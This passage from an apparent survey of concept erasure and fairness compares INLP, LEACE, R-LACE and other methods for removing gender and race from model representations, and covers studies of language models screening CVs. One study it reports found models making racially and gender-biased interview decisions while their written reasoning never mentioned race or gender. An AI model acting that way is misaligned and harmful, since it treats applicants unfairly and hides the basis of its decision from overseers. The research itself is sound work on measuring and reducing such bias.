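| Word counts | 78.2 | 80.1 | 0.203 | 0.124 | 0.894 | 0.670 |
| FastText | 78.1 | 73.0 | 0.184 | 0.089 | 0.896 | 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9 | 75.2 | 0.184 | 0.095 | 0.883 | 0.470 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for FastText and BERT but lowered accuracy by five to six points. With word vectors, De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier tried deleting names and pronouns from the text, and the correlation was still 0.71. INLP reduced it to 0.425, even though every "she" and "Mr" stayed in the biographies. Erasure did better here because biographies contain many subtler signs of gender than pronouns.

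Word counts also make it possible to see what the edit changed. In the profession classifier, the weights that changed most were those for *ms.*, *mr.*, *his* and *her*. Some other words whose weights changed a lot had no apparent connection with gender.

LEACE produced a similar result in 2023 with a much smaller edit. Belrose and colleagues reduced the RMS gap on BERT's vectors from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages over everyone, whereas the TPR gap compares people within a profession.

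### Language models that screen job applicants

These classifiers are simple by current standards. An employer can now give a language model a whole CV and ask whether to interview the candidate. The employer could try to reduce bias by hiding the candidate's race and gender or telling the model to ignore them, both of which are easier than editing the model's vectors.

Hiding a candidate's ethnicity and gender from a model is difficult. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs designed for Singapore. The models inferred ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and gender from hobbies and activities. CVs with markers of Chinese or Caucasian men did systematically better than those with markers of Malay or Indian women.

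Telling a model to ignore a concept is also unreliable. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers when they were told to disregard race and gender with their answers when they lacked that information. The instructions mostly reduced bias, but they made the answers less similar to those given without the information, and often changed how readily a model said yes. If the aim is for a model to decide as though it didn't know a person's race or gender, telling it to disregard them is a poor substitute for removing that knowledge.

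Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to remove race and gender bias from language models' hiring decisions. They took real CVs from information technology and changed only the name and pronouns, so that each CV appeared to come from a Black or White woman or man. They then asked the model whether the candidate should get an interview. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups, averaged over four different instructions not to discriminate.

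With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and bias in the four open models was below 2%. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the bias of Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6–9%. Across the study, the gaps reached 12% and consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Race and gender never appeared in the models' written reasoning, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity.

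The remedy was an edit to the internal vectors of the open models. Karvonen and Marks found a race direction and a gender direction at each layer from a separate set of synthetic prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending:

1. Average the model's vectors over the prompts for each of two groups, such as White and Black people, and take the difference between the averages.
2. Divide each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. Call it u.
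3. Find the average component along u in each group, and let m be the midpoint between the two.
4. While the model reads a CV, replace every vector v with v − (v·u − m)u, and do the same for the other attribute.

If only one attribute is edited, everyone's component along u becomes m. Using the midpoint instead of zero keeps the edit small. If the groups' average components were 40 and 42, setting both to zero would move the averages by 40 and 42, but setting both to 41 would move each by only 1. In preliminary trials, setting the component to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

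The edit reduced bias to below 2.5% in every setting and below 1% in most. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, whether the college was historically Black, such as Howard or Morehouse, or not, such as Georgetown or Emory. The directions came from prompts that signalled race in other ways, so the edit did more than neutralise a list of names.

The table shows the side effects, in per cent. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the interview rates are from the realistic setting.

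| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

General ability barely declined except in the smallest model. It is harder to assess why the interview rates changed. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to the correction of bias, and in the bare setting, where there was little bias to correct, no rate moved by more than 1.8 points. But when two groups are the same size, raising the disfavoured group's rate to match the favoured group's increases the overall rate by only half the gap between them. Correcting bias therefore doesn't easily explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B, and the edit probably made that model more lenient in general.

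### Removal without a true location

The edit does not require u to be the only direction in which the model encodes race. The rescaling in step 2 generally turns u away from the difference between the group means, so the edit is not guaranteed to produce linear guardedness, even on the prompts used to compute the averages. Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop race and gender from influencing the decision, and they tested that directly. They do not claim to have removed every trace of either attribute.

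Another study reached the same goal with a very different subspace. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models invented applicants for university places and jobs, with names that suggested a race. They searched for a subspace where replacing one applicant's component with another's makes the model decide as though the names had been swapped. The search selected directions by their effect on decisions, not by how well they predict race. For Gemma 2B, the subspace that reduced bias best had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. Replacing every applicant's component in this subspace with the average over all races reduced Gemma's bias by 37–57%. The subspace was useful for reducing bias even though a quarter of the whole space is hard to regard as the location of race.

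A practical edit has to work on inputs it wasn't built from, and the evidence that such edits do is mixed. Nguyen and Tan's subspace for university admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but their method could fail when they reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race explicitly. Karvonen and Marks's directions carried over better, from synthetic prompts to real CVs. The two studies used different models, prompts and methods, so they don't show which difference mattered.

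Results from August 2026 are also uneven. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined recommendations that models tailor to a user's apparent race, gender or age. Removing a gender direction from a Mistral model lowered the measure of gender-tagged recommendations by 0.169 and changed the measure of race-tagged ones by only 0.004, a desirable selectivity. But removing the race direction in the same setting left race-tagged recommendations almost unchanged. Finding a direction that differs between groups therefore does not guarantee that removing it will change what the model does.

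An edit that moves both groups to a midpoint also doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which group the model favours. The favoured group can change from one model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited how 14 models screen job applicants. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.12 percentage points in favour of White candidates in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and to no detectable gap in 2026. A correction that always pushed decisions towards Black candidates would have reduced the gap in the 2023 model but widened it in the 2024 model.

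The hiring experiments are also unusually favourable to erasure because every CV appears under each identity, so race and gender are unrelated to qualifications and statistical parity doesn't conflict with equalized odds. Among real applicants, experience and education may differ between groups. A model that treated identical CVs identically could then interview the groups at different rates, and an eraser fitted to those applicants could remove some information about qualifications along with information about race.

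## Where erasing a concept and reducing bias come apart

In the hiring experiments, editing the models' vectors to erase a concept also made interview rates more equal. With biographies of real people, however, an eraser can hide gender from linear probes and still leave a profession classifier almost as biased as before. A classifier can also become much fairer while its vectors still reveal gender.

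### Erasure with little change in bias

Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to erase gender from two versions of BERT and measured how this affected predictions of people's professions. The frozen version kept the weights from BERT's original training. For the fine-tuned version, they first trained the whole network further to predict professions. They then edited both versions' final vectors and retrained the linear layer that chooses the profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be right for 53.5% of people.

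| BERT version | Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | RMS TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | 99.3 | 79.1 | 0.145 | 0.813 |
| Frozen | R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.5 | 78.9 | 0.109 | 0.680 |
| Frozen | INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2 | 71.9 | 0.099 | 0.604 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 96.9 | 85.1 | 0.123 | 0.810 |
| Fine-tuned | R-LACE, 1 dimension | 54.6 | 85.1 | 0.117 | 0.794 |
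| Fine-tuned | INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.0 | 85.0 | 0.113 | 0.797 |

R-LACE succeeded on both versions as measured by the gender probe, but it removed only a quarter of the TPR gap on frozen BERT and about a twentieth on fine-tuned BERT. The second change, 0.006, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.011), so it may be chance. Removing 100 dimensions with R-LACE instead of one lowered the gaps only a little further, to 0.102 and 0.115. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between predicting gender from the vectors and the TPR gap is "not clear cut".

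They also fine-tuned BERT against an adversary trained to predict gender, but this neither erased gender nor reduced bias. Although the adversary's accuracy fell almost to chance, new probes still predicted gender with over 99% accuracy, and the gap stayed at 0.124 to 0.128.

One possible explanation for the fine-tuned result is that the edit came too late in the network. Fine-tuning adjusts every layer of BERT to help predict the profession, and the earlier layers may already have used words such as "she" to move a biography's representation towards "nurse". That influence would then be part of what the final-layer vector encodes about the profession, and removing one gender direction may leave much of it in place.

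The gap can also be unrelated to the direction the eraser removes. Suppose each biography has two numbers, (a, b), where a is 1 for women and −1 for men, and b measures how much the text sounds like a surgeon's. Half of each gender are surgeons. Among non-surgeons of each gender, b is −4 for half and 0 for half. Among surgeons, b is 2 for every man, but 0 for half of the women and 4 for the other half, perhaps because the women's biographies are more varied. A classifier that labels everyone with b above 1 a surgeon makes as few mistakes as any classifier could, but it correctly labels all of the male surgeons and only half of the female ones.

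Before the edit, a reveals everyone's gender. Since b averages zero for both women and men, LEACE deletes only a, and gender is then linearly guarded. But the classifier never used a, so the TPR gap is still 50 percentage points. Equalising the averages within each profession wouldn't reduce the gap either, because b already averages 2 for surgeons of both genders.

### A lower bias score with gender still there

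The reverse happened when Ravfogel and colleagues tested their kernel erasers with WEAT, the word-association test. Its effect size, d, is the difference between the average scores of men's and women's names, divided by the standard deviation of all the names' scores. For associations with science and art, d fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 after the edit, whichever kernel they used. But a small neural network could still recover gender with 97% accuracy, as described earlier.

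The linear eraser lowered d as much as the nonlinear ones did, and the algebra of WEAT suggests why. If every vector has length one, the score of a name w is w·(s − r), where s is the average vector of the science words and r that of the art words. The difference between the average scores of men's and women's names is therefore

(m − f)·(s − r),

where m and f are the average vectors of the men's and women's names. This depends on the names only through their averages. An edit that brings the two averages closer together will tend to lower d, even if a nonlinear classifier can still separate the genders perfectly.

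Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had shown a similar mismatch three years earlier in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They examined two sets of word vectors that other researchers had debiased. The first was the word2vec vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had edited. The second was GN-GloVe, whose training method pushes gender information into the last coordinate so that users can drop that coordinate. Both methods greatly reduced bias, defined as a word's component along the direction from *she* to *he*.

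Gonen and Goldberg removed openly gendered words such as *mother* and *queen* from the vocabulary, then labelled the other words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the gender direction in the original vectors. They ran several tests to see whether the debiased vectors still reflected these labels:

- They took the 500 most biased words of each gender and had an algorithm sort the words into two clusters without seeing the labels.
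- They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 labelled words and tested it on 4,000 others.
- They counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were male-biased, and correlated this with the word's original bias.

| Test | word2vec, original | word2vec, debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels (%) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier accuracy (%) | 98.3 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
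| Correlation of neighbours with bias, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation of neighbours with bias, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

After debiasing, *nurse* is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Removing one direction barely changes most distances between words, so words with similar stereotypes stay together. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's association with gender but "does not determine it". Their criticism prompted much of the later work on linear erasers, including INLP.

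The remaining structure may not all be bias. The female-biased words included *breastfeeding*, *sew* and *diets*, and the male-biased words included *rookie*, *teammates* and *knee surgery*. Many of the male-biased words are about sport, and good word vectors should keep sports words together. The clusters therefore partly reflect topics that correlate with gender. But Gonen and Goldberg's practical concern still holds, because a CV classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to score CVs higher for containing words typical of men's CVs, without using the gender direction.

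### Fairer decisions from the same vectors

A lower WEAT score is only a statement about words. To see whether a classifier's *decisions* can become fairer without erasure, one can change its training data and leave the vectors alone. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tried three such changes on the biographies:

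- *Scrubbing* deletes first names and words such as "she", "husband" and "Mr".
- *Subsampling* discards biographies until each profession has equally many women and men.
- *Oversampling* reaches the same balance by repeating biographies of the rarer gender.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on each dataset. To measure how easily a probe can extract gender, they calculated how many times shorter a description of the gender labels becomes with the probe's help. A higher number means gender is easier to extract. They then retrained only the network's last layer on the original, unbalanced biographies.

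| Training data | Extractability of gender | Correlation of TPR gap with share of women | Same, after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Subsampling more than halved the correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women in a profession, but did not significantly change how easily a probe could extract gender. In a version that kept RoBERTa frozen and trained only the classification layer, subsampling reduced the correlation to 0.15 without changing the vectors at all. When a profession has as many women as men in the training data, gender no longer helps predict the profession, so the classifier is less likely to learn to use it.

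Scrubbing, by contrast, made gender much harder to extract but barely changed the correlation. It nearly halved another measure of bias, which compares how often a predicted profession is correct for women and for men, so how much scrubbing reduced bias depends on the measure.

Being able to extract gender from a model's representations doesn't by itself show that the model has learned stereotypes. A RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61 for gender extractability, higher than the network fine-tuned on the original data. The biographies contain pronouns, and a probe can detect traces of them even after the text has passed through an untrained network.

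The last column gives the best reason to care about the vectors anyway. Retraining one layer on ordinary data restored most of the bias that subsampling had removed. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial and warn that bias may return when somebody reuses the model for another task. This is a serious problem for an organisation that publishes vectors for others to build on, but it matters less to an employer who trains a classifier once and controls it afterwards.

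Counterfactual data augmentation, another way to change the data, adds a gender-swapped copy of each training sentence about a man. Orgad and colleagues applied it to coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words refer to the same person. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy", the system should link "she" to the physician, against the stereotype. Before augmentation, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 6.6 points higher on sentences that fit stereotypes than on those that didn't. Augmentation cut the difference to 2.3 points. In this case the vectors changed as well, since a profession's stereotypical gender was then harder for a probe to extract from the vector for its name.

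Erasing gender altogether can also be the wrong goal when a task depends on it. In "Mary called John before she left", a coreference system needs gender to link "she" to Mary. It should use the gender of pronouns and names but ignore the gender stereotypes attached to *physician*. A system that detects abuse of women may need to recognise that a message is about women. Counterfactual augmentation suits such tasks because it weakens the association between gender and occupation without removing gender information.

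One can also reduce bias by constraining the classifier's outputs. In the surgeon example from the previous section, the classifier recognised 60% of the women surgeons and 80% of the men. Lowering the threshold for women until it recognises 80% of them closes the TPR gap without changing any vectors, though it will usually also mislabel more women as surgeons. This method requires knowing each person's gender, and different thresholds for women and men may be unacceptable or unlawful. In 2021, Veitch and colleagues proposed a less direct approach, a training penalty on differences between the model's output distributions for different groups. Saillenfest and Lemberger contrast this approach with their own eraser. Which distributions to compare depends on assumptions about what causes what in the data.

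### Whether measures of the vectors predict biased decisions

Many researchers have worked as though bias in vectors reliably predicts bias in decisions, which would make the mismatches described so far exceptions. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 conference papers since the start of that year that used WEAT or its sentence version.

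To test the assumption, they made some word vectors more biased and others less biased. They used two methods. In one, they removed stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text. In the other, they moved the finished vectors, for example pushing *she* and *housekeeper* apart to reduce bias or together to increase it. They then used the vectors in systems for coreference resolution in English and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of models, they compared WEAT scores with the differences in precision and recall between groups.

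No correlation between bias in the word vectors and bias in the task held across tasks, languages and types of vector. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation in coreference resolution with word2vec vectors, and it disappeared with fastText vectors. In English hate speech detection, higher bias on WEAT went with a larger recall gap after edits to the finished vectors, but with a smaller gap after edits to the training text.

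These results are strong evidence against using WEAT as a substitute for testing an application. They are weaker evidence about erasers, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out methods that remove a gender subspace. They did so because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that such methods leave words' neighbours mostly unchanged.

Part of the mismatch also arose because the metrics measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the applications' test data. It found moderate to high correlations for coreference resolution but little or none for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system's F1 scores differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences.

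The choice of texts matters for probes too. In the coreference experiments of Orgad and colleagues, the extractability of gender explained 82% of the variance in the F1 difference between models. For the biographies, it explained only 5% of the variance in the correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women, and 30% after the last layer was retrained. Both comparisons measured extractability and bias on the same texts. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured extractability on a different dataset, extractability explained only 2.5% of the variance in bias. A probe's results may therefore be some evidence about bias on the inputs it was tested on, but very little evidence about the model in general.

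The evidence on recent language models is still mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews studies that found weak links between internal bias and biased behaviour after fine-tuning, and others that found stronger links when users adapt a model by prompting. This may be because prompting leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning can change how the model uses what it has learned. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured bias the same way in the original model and in its later tasks, and found that bias can carry over from the model to those tasks.

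*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) reports a sharp contrast between what models associate with a surname and how they treat the person who has it. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which signal an elite background. It first gave eight models only a surname and had them divide 100 points between possible answers about the person's university or school. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status answers 62 more points when the surname was elite than when it was common. The models then scored applications for academic places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. For Gemini and four other models, the effect of an elite surname was within 0.1 standard deviations of zero.

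Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). This estimate is very imprecise because there were so few models, and almost none of them favoured elite surnames, so there was little bias to predict. The study also measured associations by prompting the models, not from their internal vectors. Even so, Gemini clearly distinguished elite surnames from others, and this hardly affected its decisions in these tests, so erasing the association could not have made those decisions much fairer.

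### A stronger eraser, another layer or a different target

A defender of erasure could argue that these failures come from weak or misplaced erasers. R-LACE hides gender only from linear predictors, so a nonlinear eraser might do better. Saillenfest and Lemberger erased gender from BERT's vectors with LEOPARD, their nonlinear eraser, and then trained neural networks to predict professions from the result. The last column of the table shows the gap between the share of women and the share of men whom the network assigned to each profession, summed over the 28 professions. Under statistical parity, this sum would be zero.

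| Dimensions kept | Profession accuracy (%) | RMS TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women | Total difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 79.5 | 0.156 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 350 | 72.7 | 0.104 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 250 | 70.1 | 0.106 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 0.082 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

This improves on linear erasure. With 250 dimensions, the gaps remained but were largely no longer correlated with the share of women in each profession. However, the improvement came with a considerable loss of accuracy, which may explain part of it, since a classifier that assigns everyone the same profession has no TPR gap.

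With 50 dimensions, a gender probe was only 0.6 percentage points better than a constant guess, but the total difference in predictions between women and men was still half its original size. If the vectors had contained no information about gender, that difference would have been zero apart from sampling error. Vectors can contain information about gender that doesn't improve a probe's accuracy. For example, if 53.5% of the people are men, and a classifier labels 3% of the women and 2.7% of the men as dentists, the label is evidence that somebody is a woman, but "man" is still the better guess, so the label doesn't make the probe more accurate.

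Even complete erasure would not guarantee a small TPR gap. In the surgeon example, 100 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men are surgeons. A classifier whose input is independent of gender must label equal shares of women and men as surgeons. If it labels 250 of each, it could correctly label all 100 female surgeons but at most 250 of the 400 male surgeons (62.5%).

Editing a different layer is more promising in some models. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model, and found that its input vectors encode gender very locally. Changing the bias in those vectors changed the model's later behaviour. The paper argues that debiasing internal vectors is viable only if they are causally linked to that behaviour. The hiring study edited every layer, so it didn't have to choose one.

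The defender's third option is to change the target and equalise the averages within each profession, which is closer to what the TPR gap measures. The INLP experiment that roughly halved the gap on BERT trained its probes within professions, but it also removed hundreds of directions, so the choice of target may not be what reduced the gap. TC-LEACE would be a cleaner test, but the experiments described above measured its leakage and task performance, not gaps in how a classifier treats two groups.

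Equal averages within professions would not be enough in the example with a and b, because female surgeons' scores varied more than male surgeons'. The full distributions of women's and men's vectors would have to match within every profession. Every classifier that used only those vectors would then satisfy equalized odds. But this runs into the conflict described earlier, because where gender and profession are associated, gender would stay partly predictable overall unless the edit also destroyed the information about profession.
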